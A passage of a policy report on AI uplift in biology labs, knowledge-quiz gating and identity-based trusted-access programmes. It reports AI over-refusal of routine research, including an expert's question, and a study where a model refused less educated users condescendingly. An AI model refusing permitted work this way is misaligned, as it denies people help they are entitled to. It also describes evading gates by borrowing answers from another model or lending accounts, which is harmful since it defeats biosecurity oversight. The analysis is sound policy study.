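The last figure is uncertain because the study reports three successes in the control group, but the attempts it describes include only two. The numbers are tiny either way, and if AI made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least this large favouring AI would still occur about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck. In preparatory sessions, an earlier version of ChatGPT kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none.

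The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found larger effects. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for one difficult virology procedure with a model as with the internet alone. This agrees with Zhang's result, since writing a protocol is closer to what Zhang's novices did than to work at the bench. The institute also says that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. Some of Hong's novices also succeeded, with and without a model.

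### Bad advice or clumsy hands

Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks make the models look better than they are because experts write the questions. Unlike a trained person, a beginner may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. Some skills are also easier to show than to describe, and both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Participants may also have used the models badly. Two in five of those with access never uploaded a picture, though people who used the models more did not succeed more often at cell culture.

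In November 2026 Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, who work at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, published a different explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, based on the participants' notebooks and chat logs. The DNA task began with desk work, in which participants chose which pieces to join and by what method. Of the 60 people with models who ordered materials, the original paper counted 56 as having chosen correctly. Rodriguez and his co-authors found that many had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones.

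Of the 60 people, 31 used an approach that could not have worked. Of the other 29, 17 failed in the lab and 12 succeeded. The success rate for the lab work could be as high as 41%, although those 29 may have been the more capable students.

Much of the gap between test scores and practical performance therefore appeared in written work too. Models that outscored virologists on a benchmark gave beginners wrong advice about a problem that needed no laboratory. Zhang's novices likewise got less out of the models than the models could deliver alone. Unlike benchmark questions, which include every relevant fact, beginners' own questions often leave out the fact that matters.

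### What a correct answer shows about the person

Correct answers to questions like those in the Virology Capabilities Test used to be a fair sign of training, because the easiest way to learn them was to spend years in a laboratory. Suppose 1,000 people each answer one such question, and 100 of them are novices. At the rates that Zhang and colleagues measured, about 200 of the 900 experts get it right. If the novices have only the internet, five of them pass and make up 2.5% of those who do. With AI models, 28 novices pass and make up 12%, more than their 10% share of the whole group. In both cases, about 700 experts fail and are turned away.

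A correct answer is not evidence of laboratory ability either. Hong's participants had access to largely the same models that helped novices outscore experts on written tests, but only four in 77 finished the central tasks. However, no study has given both kinds of test to the same people, so the link between written scores and laboratory performance remains unmeasured. Hong's trial also included no trained biologists, so nobody can calculate how well its tasks would separate them from beginners.

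All the participants in these studies were novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that the gain from AI may depend on what the user already knows, and that experts in neighbouring fields may use it to fill gaps in their knowledge. A chemist who can already handle laboratory equipment might gain more in the laboratory than a film graduate.

### Newer models and longer practice

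Every model in these trials dates from 2025 or earlier. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly worded questions better. They expect a new trial with these models to find more benefit. No such trial seems to have been published, so the laboratory results show what AI could do for beginners in mid-2025.

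The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) ranks its model among the best on the Virology Capabilities Test. It uses only the text questions from the current 279-question version of the test, and experts averaged 21.1% on those questions. The report cautions that the score reflects practical knowledge, not the ability to carry out a whole project.

Developers have also started to test models on messier material. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which models interpret raw experimental data, including failed experiments and ambiguous images. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor but that models still fall short in some areas.

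Inexperience may be a weaker barrier than the trial's headline result suggests, even without better models. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak warn biosecurity specialists against relying on it. The Massachusetts trial gives them some support. Its researchers had expected cell culture to be hard to learn without a mentor, yet more than half of the control group, who had only the internet, managed it within eight weeks.

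## Proposed knowledge checks for hazardous AI assistance

If an AI company could tell trained biologists from beginners, it could answer the biologists' dual-use questions and refuse everyone else's. It might look for signs of expertise in how a person writes, or give them a short quiz before helping. Hardly anyone has written about this idea, and nobody seems to have tried it in practice. AI companies do exempt some users from their safety filters, but they choose those users by vetting them.

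### Published proposals

The most explicit proposal comes from the blogger Bryson, in *When AI Rejects Your Questions*. Bryson reports that a chatbot refused to answer when asked whether anyone had published a paper on a certain use of a miniature laboratory device. Bryson, who once wrote rules for filtering spam out of company email, suggests that chatbots score their users in a similar way. Everyone would start with a low score, which would rise if they connected through a university's network and fall if they asked suspicious questions.

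One part of the score, "User Knowledge", covers whether the user knows the jargon, whether an expert seems to have written the question, and how naive the question sounds. Bryson would hide the score from users and deduct points from anyone who asked about it, so a researcher with a low score could not find out why or appeal. Bryson reports no trial of the system.

Other proposals rely on an outside body to confirm expertise. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes that AI systems refuse ambiguous requests by default and let users unlock them by category. In its biology example, an identity check unlocks moderate-risk topics and a biosafety certificate unlocks high-risk ones. Such a certificate partly records a knowledge test that the user took earlier under someone else's supervision. The paper takes up an open problem from a 2024 survey of technical AI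 governance, which suggested that users might authenticate themselves as, for example, certified cybersecurity experts, but called such schemes hypothetical.

Wybitul distrusts evidence from the chat, because the user supplies all of it and can easily make it up. The same objection applies to Bryson's knowledge score and to any quiz a user takes at home.

Three proposals for controlling access to hazardous AI help in biology do not include a knowledge test. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends giving virologists dual-use help "after proper verification" but does not say how to verify them. *BioTIER* (2026) divides biological questions into three sets by risk. Models would answer the middle set for verified researchers and refuse the most dangerous set for everyone. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* suggests a separate biology service with traceable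 accounts, a higher price and automated monitoring.

### Judging expertise from a chat

The relevant experiments come from researchers who want chatbots to answer at the right level for each user. These users have no reason to lie about what they know.

In *Clarify User Expertise*, Cao and Huang (2026) asked GPT-4o five times per question to rate the writer's expertise on a five-level scale from novice to expert, or to answer "unknown". Agreement among the five runs was 41 for advanced questions and 31 for school science, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. The model answered "unknown" 83% of the time on the school questions. With simulated users whose levels were known, it identified the level 16% to 20% of the time, no better than picking one of the five at random. Cao and Huang point out that anyone can paste a question full of jargon from the web.

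The researchers then built a system that first asks the user questions, in an average of 1.2 rounds. With human participants, it identified the right level of expertise 56% to 77% of the time, depending on the model and the set of questions. This is the closest thing to a published trial of a quiz, but it is poor evidence that a gate would work, because the researchers told each participant which level to play and supplied a list of concepts that someone at that level should know. Rating a participant who was playing an expert as an expert counted as a success, whatever the person really knew, but at a gate it could be a false acceptance.

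Park, Tark and Gong (2026), in *ExPerT*, added typing rhythm as a clue to expertise. They asked 40 students of chemistry, computer science and business to research tasks in all three fields with a chatbot. The students typed 1,270 questions and rated their own expertise on each. Experts typed technical terms faster and more evenly than beginners. The system's estimates from wording and rhythm together were off by an average of 0.40 levels on a five-level scale, compared with 0.49 from wording alone and 1.16 for the best earlier method.

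That earlier method is a weak comparison. More than half of the questions came from self-described novices, so a program that always answered "novice" would have been off by only about 0.95. The new system clearly beats that program too, but it had ten earlier questions from the same person to learn from, each with an honest self-rating. A gate would have no such examples for a new user, and people seeking access would have a reason to overrate themselves. Pasted text also has no typing rhythm.

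### The case for a quiz

AI companies' current filters are bad at separating legitimate science from threats. In *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a benchmark of 107 tasks, models refused between 7% and 74% of routine research tasks and between 1% and 62% of tasks written to represent threats. Models that refused more of one kind also refused more of the other (correlation 0.91), which suggests that they were reacting to the wording. Models refused real research more often than the invented threats.

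bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) gives an example from September. Joshua Quick, an expert molecular biologist, wrote a question about how a method of preparing patients' samples works. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. The older Claude Opus 5 answered, and so did every open-weight model that the researchers tried. A system that had recognised Quick's expertise might have helped him.

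The strongest argument for a quiz concerns uplift, the difference a model makes to what someone can do. Company safety frameworks describe the dangerous cases in terms of uplift. The table lists the levels that Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* define for chemical and biological weapons.

| Company and level | Whom the model helps | What the help achieves |
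| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, lower threshold | People "with basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | Known types of weapon |
| Anthropic, higher threshold | Well-funded teams without a world-leading specialist | New types of weapon |
| OpenAI, tier 1 | Experts | Minor uplift |
| OpenAI, tier 2 | "Novice actors", who have a basic relevant technical background | Known threats |
| OpenAI, tier 3 | Experts | A highly dangerous new threat |

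OpenAI puts minor help to experts in its lowest tier, and both companies take help to people with little training more seriously. A defender of quizzes can therefore argue that an expert who passes already knows most of what the model would tell them. The risk from answering someone is roughly the chance that they mean harm multiplied by how much the answer helps them. A quiz cannot measure the chance that someone means harm, but it might admit only people whom the answer would help little. An ill-meaning expert who got in would then add little risk, because they could have managed without the model.

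A quiz also requires no passport, employer, certificate or name, so an independent scientist anywhere could take one in a few minutes. Wybitul concedes that certificates could exclude legitimate researchers in countries that do not issue them, and that linking real identities to requests creates risks of surveillance and leaks.

The frameworks support this argument less well than they appear to. The novices they describe have a basic technical background, and many people with a science degree could pass an easy quiz. The quiz would have to separate these novices from working specialists, and that gap is much narrower than the one between specialists and the general public. The highest level in each framework concerns people who would pass even a hard quiz. Anthropic's covers teams that might include recent PhDs from leading universities.

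### Trained people who did harm

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Masami Tsuchiya, its leading chemist, had a master's degree in chemistry. Ikuo Hayashi, one of the men who released the gas, was a heart surgeon. Seiichi Endo, who ran the movement's biological work, had been a graduate researcher at Kyoto University. All three would presumably have passed a knowledge test in their own fields.

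Bruce Ivins is a disputed case. He was a microbiologist who spent decades working on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland. In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people and made 17 others ill. Ivins helped the FBI analyze the evidence early on and later became its main suspect. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so no court ever tested the case. The Justice Department concluded in 2010 that he had acted alone. A year later, a National Research Council panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the spores had come from, and some of his colleagues never accepted that he was guilty. Whether or not he sent the letters, a test of his anthrax knowledge would not have ruled him out, and his employer would have vouched for his expertise.

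Defenders of the quiz can answer that neither Aum nor the sender of the letters had a chatbot, so refusing them AI help would have prevented nothing. That reply is strong for the letters but weaker for Aum. Aum's chemists succeeded, but its members with relevant degrees tried and failed to make effective biological weapons, and those attempts are not known to have made anyone ill. These members might well have passed a quiz, and they could have gained a lot from an assistant that knew more than they did.

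A more recent case shows how little expertise reveals about intent. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) describes a September company report that identified about 35 research efforts with potentially worrying activity over 30 days. In the five cases the report described in detail, "working scientists" had got around Anthropic's regional blocks and tried to hide the purpose of their work. Anthropic could not tell whether they meant harm or were doing legitimate research. It blocked the accounts voluntarily, and *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) warns that there are no legal guardrails against such use. A quiz would have admitted these scientists and left Anthropic just as unsure about them, because passing, as with the pilots' and pesticide exams, is some evidence of competence but almost no evidence of good faith.

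### Who gains most from help

Experts may also gain more than beginners, because they can act on advice. NTI's *Risky Business* reports that when OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, it said the product could contribute to biological threats by teaching beginners and by making experts more effective. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that novices and experts can both cause biological harm without AI, and that AI's effect on the risk varies by scenario.

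To see why the people in the middle matter, suppose that AI help triples a person's odds of completing a difficult project, whatever their starting point. The factor of three is invented.

| Chance of success without AI | Chance with AI | Gain in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.2 |
| 10% | 25% | 15 |
| 50% | 75% | 25 |
| 95% | 98.3% | 3.3 |

Even with AI help, a complete beginner almost always fails, and a master would nearly always succeed without it, so someone with partial skill gains most. On this model, the argument that people who pass the quiz gain little from the help holds only if the quiz is so hard that nobody but masters can pass. But trained virologists averaged 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test, so a quiz that hard would exclude most of the scientists it is meant to serve.

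The defenders' case is helped by the fact that there are far more beginners than half-trained specialists. If they are equally likely to mean harm, a hundred beginners who each gain 0.2 points add about as much risk as one person who gains 15 or 25. Experts can also already get much of what a model offers from colleagues and journals, so its effect on them would be smaller than a tripling.

Nobody has measured whether beginners or experts in neighbouring fields gain more from AI in the laboratory, because the Massachusetts trial included only beginners. If experts in neighbouring fields do use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, the riskiest people to admit could be those who know enough to pass a quiz but cannot yet do the work.

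### When another model supplies the answers

Novices with chatbots have outscored experts on two of three practical biology tests, so the value of a quiz depends on how many people would use a chatbot to answer it.

Suppose that 1,000 people ask for dual-use help, and 200 of them are untrained, so the base rate *b* is 20%. Trained people pass the quiz 70% of the time. Untrained people pass 10% of the time on their own and 90% of the time with answers from another model. If a share *h* of the untrained people borrow answers, their overall pass rate is

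f = 0.9h + 0.1(1 − h)

Putting this *f* into the formula from the start of the report gives the share of admitted people who are untrained. All the pass rates here are invented.

| Untrained people who borrow answers | Untrained people who pass | Likelihood ratio | Untrained people admitted | Their share of those admitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10% | 7 | 20 | 3.4% |
| 25% | 30% | 2.3 | 60 | 9.7% |
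| 50% | 50% | 1.4 | 100 | 15.2% |
| 75% | 70% | 1 | 140 | 20% |
| All | 90% | 0.8 | 180 | 24.3% |

If no untrained people borrow answers, the quiz cuts their share from 20% of those who take it to 3.4% of those who pass. Once three in four of them borrow answers, the quiz no longer reduces their share. In every row of the table, it also turns away 240 trained people, unless they borrow answers too. In that case both groups pass 90% of the time, so the quiz again doesn't reduce the untrained share.

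The averages probably make the quiz look more effective than it is. A curious student may give up at the first question, whereas someone planning an attack has a strong reason to find the answer. The untrained people the quiz stops would then be mostly harmless, and most of the dangerous ones would get through with borrowed answers.

Defenders of knowledge checks can reply that a little friction still deters impulsive people, and that a chatbot could ask follow-up questions that are awkward to relay. Typing rhythm might also help, at least until people learned that it was being measured. These measures would work somewhat against a lazy user, but less well against someone with a second capable model open, who could paste the follow-up questions into it.

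An untrained user could pass the check by asking another model for the answers, since other models have no reason to refuse questions harmless enough to put to every stranger. Using hazardous questions instead would spread dangerous material through the company's own quiz. And if another model readily gives hazardous answers, the untrained user may not need to pass the gate.

### Students and people changing fields

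People usually ask for help with things they don't know, so a quiz at the moment of asking works against typical users. In the study by Park and colleagues, users rated themselves in the top two levels of expertise for only 165 of the 1,270 questions. A gate that required one of those levels would have refused the other 87%, even though the tasks were ordinary study exercises. This is partly because everyone had to do tasks outside their own field, but students and people moving between disciplines routinely do the same. As Cao and Huang note, a doctoral student in computer science can be a novice in physics.

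Letting a model form its own impression of the user introduces other biases. For *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) placed short biographies of imaginary users before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Claude Opus, a leading model at the time, refused to answer almost 11% of the time when the user was a less educated non-native speaker of English, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. In one refusal, it called a topic "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village", although it could answer the same question for others. The researchers rated 44% of its refusals to less educated users as condescending, patronising or mocking. For some of these users, the refused topics included anatomy and nuclear power.

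GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused such users about as rarely as they refused anyone else. The models are from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The researchers also acknowledge that their biographies may exaggerate stereotypes. The result still counts against scoring users on how expert they sound, since a fluent amateur could sound more knowledgeable than a scientist writing in a third language. A quiz with fixed answers would at least be graded by the same key for everyone, though its wording could also confuse second-language speakers.

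Wybitul defends access checks with a good argument that also applies to a quiz. If a company requires the quiz only for requests it would otherwise refuse, students who pass get an answer and those who fail are no worse off. The argument no longer holds if the company also gates questions it now answers freely. Wybitul accepts that this would burden legitimate users, but estimates that even requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries.

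That is a small share of all queries, but it would repeatedly affect the same biologists, medical workers and students. A student at a good university who fails the quiz can ask a supervisor, but someone who is teaching themselves or working at a poorly equipped laboratory may have nobody else to ask. A test without paperwork looked most attractive for these people.

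## Trusted-access programmes that check identity instead

AI companies that restrict help with hazardous tasks have mostly asked applicants who they are and whom they work for, and seldom what they know. In a trusted-access programme, a company vets people or organisations and then gives them access to a model with fewer restrictions than the public version. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all opened such programmes for computer security in 2026, and OpenAI also runs them for biology.

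A filter that checks only the request has trouble with security work. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a developer who wants to fix the flaws or from someone who wants to exploit them. Many defenders were getting high refusal rates from leading models last summer, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

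### How OpenAI vets security researchers

OpenAI started its trusted-access pilot in February 2026 with an automated identity check for individuals and an invitation-only scheme for teams that needed more permissive models. In April it added tiers, the highest of which gives access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse fewer security tasks. OpenAI explains in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it relies on identity checks because it wanted "clear, objective criteria" so that it would not have to decide arbitrarily who counts as legitimate.

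The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue gives defenders the general models without the filters that screen security requests. Daybreak Red adds models trained to find flaws and build working attacks on systems the user has permission to test.

An individual applicant goes through four steps:

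1. The applicant shows a government identity document to Persona, an outside company that checks identities.
2. OpenAI runs "know your customer" checks, the kind of screening that banks do on new clients, and looks at signals such as the condition of the applicant's device.
3. OpenAI considers the risk and the work the applicant has in mind, and decides on a level of access. Buying a subscription or signing a contract does not guarantee approval.
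4. The applicant protects the account with a passkey, a cryptographic credential that replaces the password, and keeps it on a physical device such as a USB security key.

Sources give two start dates for the last step because OpenAI tightened the rule. *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (OpenAI, 2026), published in April, gives 1 June as the start date for a rule that covered only individuals using the most permissive models and still let them keep the passkey in software. Since 1 September, all individual members have needed a hardware-backed passkey. Members who don't comply keep ChatGPT but go back to the standard level of access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Yubico (2026), which makes security keys, confirmed that the September rule took effect on time.

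OpenAI measured how much difference a tier makes by giving its models a set of advanced security requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack, and counting how often the models complied.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public version | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

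The top tier, Red, mainly changes which requests the model will carry out. The general model did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on one of OpenAI's tests of finding and reporting flaws, so the public version already has much of the ability. Wrongly admitting someone to the Red tier is therefore serious, because they go from having almost every such request refused to having 19 in 20 carried out.

In November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, which its researchers used to build working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that 588 of the flaws were previously unknown. OpenAI released the model to a few approved Red customers first and planned to extend it to the rest within weeks.

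### What biologists must show

The form for OpenAI's biology programme is for organisations. According to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the person who fills it in must provide:

- an identity that OpenAI can verify
- a verifiable affiliation with the organisation
- authority to apply on the organisation's behalf
- a biology research purpose consistent with the institution's mission

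The last requirement lets OpenAI compare the applicant's account with something the applicant didn't write. Questions about antibodies are plausible from a vaccine maker but not from a property company. None of the requirements tests knowledge of biology, although an institution that employs biologists has presumably already checked their knowledge.

The terms also cover what happens after approval, including ways for staff to report misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a named person who watches for insider threats. The organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse. OpenAI can ask for more documents at any time and can suspend access at its own discretion, without a refund.

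OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes another scheme, for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls before granting access. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but the models still block help with weapons.

### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic began with two programmes in April. Project Glasswing gave organisations that secure critical software access to Claude Mythos, the company's most capable models for hacking. It started with about 50 partners, according to Davison's *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (2026). The Cyber Verification Program relaxed the safeguards on other Claude models for vetted security teams. In October Anthropic merged the two into one programme with three tiers, which it announced in *Expanding the Cyber Verification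 Program* (2026). The table draws on Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report.

| Tier | Who can get in | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defense | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reported flaws | Responding to incidents, analysing malware |
| Red Team | Organisations only | The same, plus authorised attempts to break into systems |
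| Specialized | A small group of organisations that Anthropic vets together with the US government | Testing power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks |

Applicants to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* supply details of the organisation and the person applying, a description of their security work, and a signed statement that they have the security controls their tier requires. Anthropic accepts only a physical government document as proof of identity, and rejects scans, student cards, mobile driving licences and temporary paper documents. It aims to answer within seven business days.

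Anthropic may refuse applicants for reasons that have little to do with their honesty. It considers the legal environment an organisation works in, including the risk that someone could force the organisation to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police.

Google's Fairwind Program opened in September. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google checks each organisation's security history and whether it has operated ethically. Members must authenticate each user, limit access to their internal security teams and track who uses the model. Organisations apply through their Google Cloud account team, and Google mentions no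 separate route for individuals. The programme began with a small, cheap model, but by November Google was also offering vetted defenders its frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, without cyber guardrails.

### Where skill still counts

Skill still matters in these applications. In June OpenAI told organisations that it might ask about their cybersecurity capabilities, and it considers how much an applicant could strengthen computer security more widely. As the table shows, Anthropic's Defense tier is open to researchers with a record of reported vulnerabilities.

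Such a record is better evidence than a quiz score because it takes time to build, other people have checked it, and a chatbot cannot supply it on the spot. It is also some evidence of good faith, because the researcher told the software's maker about a flaw that criminals might have paid for. However, it may become weaker evidence of skill as AI models find more of the flaws. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July with Claude's help.

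### Wybitul's plan to unlock topics

Wybitul's plan to unlock topics by category predates the security programmes and is finer-grained. Experts would sort sensitive topics by risk, and software would check each answer against those categories as the model produced it. If the user lacked the credential for an answer's category, the system would refuse and name the check the user needed to pass. In a borderline case, it could answer anyway and log the conversation more closely.

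Wybitul's main argument is that identity documents and biosafety certificates are harder to fake than anything the user writes in the chat, because they are issued by a third party. Refusing grey-area questions by default would also make it harder to assemble a dangerous answer from questions that each look ordinary.

Existing identity services charge a one-off fee of under $2 per user, so checking 10,000 researchers would cost less than $20,000, not including the cost of having someone examine a biosafety certificate or telephone a laboratory. According to Wybitul, a check on every question about pathogens would affect 0.85% of queries, compared with the roughly 0.5% that one existing type of filter refuses by mistake.

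Wybitul also lists weaknesses. Some dangerous knowledge may be indispensable for harmless work, in which case sorting by topic would not separate the two. Some credentials may be too hard to get, and the software would sometimes misclassify answers. Nobody had tested any of the ways of classifying content for this purpose.

The companies' programmes follow the same principle but unlock whole fields or types of work. Wybitul thought it impractical to train a separate model for each permission, since a company might need dozens. But OpenAI has done this for security, where it needs only one or two such models.

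### What a verified name adds

An identity check does little to separate honest people from dishonest ones at the moment of entry. Most would-be attackers have a passport too, so the likelihood ratio for good faith may be close to 1, as it is for a quiz. The advantages come from what a programme can do with a person's name before and after granting access.

Checking identity makes it possible to keep a record of what each person asks. A company can connect one person's questions over several months and notice a pattern that no single question reveals, and the police have somewhere to start if something goes wrong. Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Wybitul sees this audit trail and deterrence as the two purposes of identity checks for moderately risky topics.

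An identity check can deter people with bad intentions from applying. Suppose that 95% of honest applicants pass the check, and that 95% of people with bad intentions could pass it but half of them don't apply because they don't want their name on file. Then 47.5% of people with bad intentions get in, and the likelihood ratio is 2. The half is a guess. Officials who studied identity checks at pesticide exams expected only "minimal deterrence", but that may not apply here, because a pesticide exam doesn't create a log of what the buyer does afterwards.

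A company that checks identity can also revoke people's access and keep them from returning. Suppose that ten people with bad intentions get in, and that monitoring has a 20% chance of catching each of them in any given week. After ten weeks, about one still has access. If the gate were a quiz, those who were caught could open new accounts and give the same answers, and all ten might still have access. The comparison assumes that the company recognises people who apply twice, which is also the purpose of the personhood credentials proposed as a replacement for CAPTCHA.

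Records and revocation don't help much when a single session is enough to do the damage. The vetting then has to work before access is granted, as the government's checks on foreign flight students are meant to. An AI company usually has less information, mostly documents and statements from the applicant, unless a government takes part, as in Anthropic's highest tier.

### Who is left out

These programmes are easier for institutions to enter than for individuals. Anthropic offers individuals only its lowest tier, and only on a paid plan. OpenAI's biology form does not accommodate scientists without an organisation. Affiliation matters even where safety is not the issue. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* allows only principal investigators or their equivalents at academic or nonprofit institutions to register for a subscription plan aimed at scientists, so a doctoral student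 would need a supervisor to apply on their behalf.

People in poorer countries may also lack an acceptable document, or an employer whose existence an American company can easily confirm. Hardware keys cost money and have to be delivered, though OpenAI accepts any compatible key, and in September Yubico extended its discounted bundle for OpenAI users to ten more countries, including Egypt, Malaysia and Mexico. A country's politics can also count against its residents. FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models* reports that OpenAI is tightening its restrictions on high-risk jurisdictions. As with the explosives law that bars most foreigners, a rule like this turns away many harmless people because of where they are.

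The companies have answered part of this objection. OpenAI accepts individuals into Daybreak, and Anthropic accepts unpaid maintainers of open-source software. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services, in the United States and abroad. But large firms were among the first to get access. Of the 17 companies in OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), eight are banks or asset managers. OpenAI also gave some of its grants to smaller security firms.

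Identity checks give up the best feature of a quiz, which is that it would let an unaffiliated researcher in on merit. Wybitul suggests manual approval for people who cannot get the usual credentials. That would need staff who can judge an unfamiliar applicant in another country, which would raise the cost above $2.

### Passports, faces and stored conversations

To join, people hand over information they cannot easily replace. Anthropic leaves the identity document and selfie with Persona and limits by contract what its partners may do with them. According to Windows Report's *Anthropic May Require Some Claude Users to Verify Identity With Government IDs*, the company may in some cases also store a face geometry template, a set of measurements taken from the pictures. A leak of this information would be permanent, as it would be for the facts behind credit-history questions.

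The conversations are sensitive too. A security team may describe flaws in its own systems that it has not yet fixed, so its stored chats would be useful to a thief. The AI company also needs those chats for monitoring, so privacy conflicts with keeping the record that makes identity checks worthwhile. OpenAI's trusted access does not include data deletion by default, and the company warns that permissive models may come with limits on deletion. Anthropic is preparing a system that would let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control, and some organisations with an existing exemption can already join without data retention. Neither arrangement does much for an individual who applies alone.

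### Insiders and borrowed accounts

A check on identity and employment will pass a trusted employee who means harm. If Bruce Ivins did send the anthrax letters, he would have met every requirement on OpenAI's biology form, since his identity and affiliation were real and his purpose fitted his institute exactly. OpenAI makes the institution responsible for watching its own people, which is sensible, but the result depends on how well the institution does it, and if Ivins was guilty, the government laboratory where he worked failed to stop him.

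The research efforts that Anthropic blocked in September raise the same problem, because the people involved were working scientists. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that some requests reached Claude through a platform that served many life-science researchers. In such a case the company knows which account sent a request but not which person made it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict customers from passing access on to others. Anthropic makes a partial exception for security firms, whose staff may use the model on a client's behalf if Anthropic approves the service and the client sees only the finished work.

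A stolen account can defeat an identity check, much as a borrowed answer can defeat a knowledge test. Thieves can copy passwords and API keys, the strings of text that software uses to identify itself to an AI service. Anthropic's Defense members have until 15 December 2026 to stop using API keys, which until then expire every seven days. A hardware-backed passkey is much harder to steal because the secret never leaves the device, but the owner can still lend the device or type in someone else's questions. Lending an account is riskier than lending an answer, because the borrower's actions are tied to the lender's name.

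### Missing numbers

Google had more than 650 partners when Fairwind opened, compared with about 50 initially for Glasswing. In April, OpenAI announced that it planned to expand its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

OpenAI's announcements of February, April and August, Google's launch post and Anthropic's help page give no figures for applicants refused, members expelled or misuse by approved users. Outsiders can't calculate a likelihood ratio without knowing how many honest applicants fail and how many dishonest ones pass. Anthropic's figure of 129,000 vulnerabilities, from a survey of a limited number of partners, is good evidence that access helps defenders, but it doesn't show how many other defenders the company turned away or whether it let in anyone it shouldn't have.

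### Models that anyone can download

All these gates run on the companies' own servers. A developer who releases a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot check who runs it afterwards or revoke anyone's access. OpenAI acknowledged in February that many models capable of security work, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available. In biology, open-weight models already answer some questions that Claude Opus 5.5 refuses, such as Joshua Quick's about patient samples.

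Restricting access to a model can still be worthwhile if it is much better than the unrestricted ones. The companies describe the benefit as time. OpenAI writes of a "narrowing window" for defenders, and Google of a head start. The Linux figures suggest that a few months matter. With GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's researchers produced working attacks on more than five times as many flaws as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the best models for such work at the time. The gate will not hold for long, but it is useful if defenders can fix the flaws before attackers get a comparable model. The benefit is smaller in biology, because hospitals cannot remove patients' vulnerability to disease the way companies patch servers.
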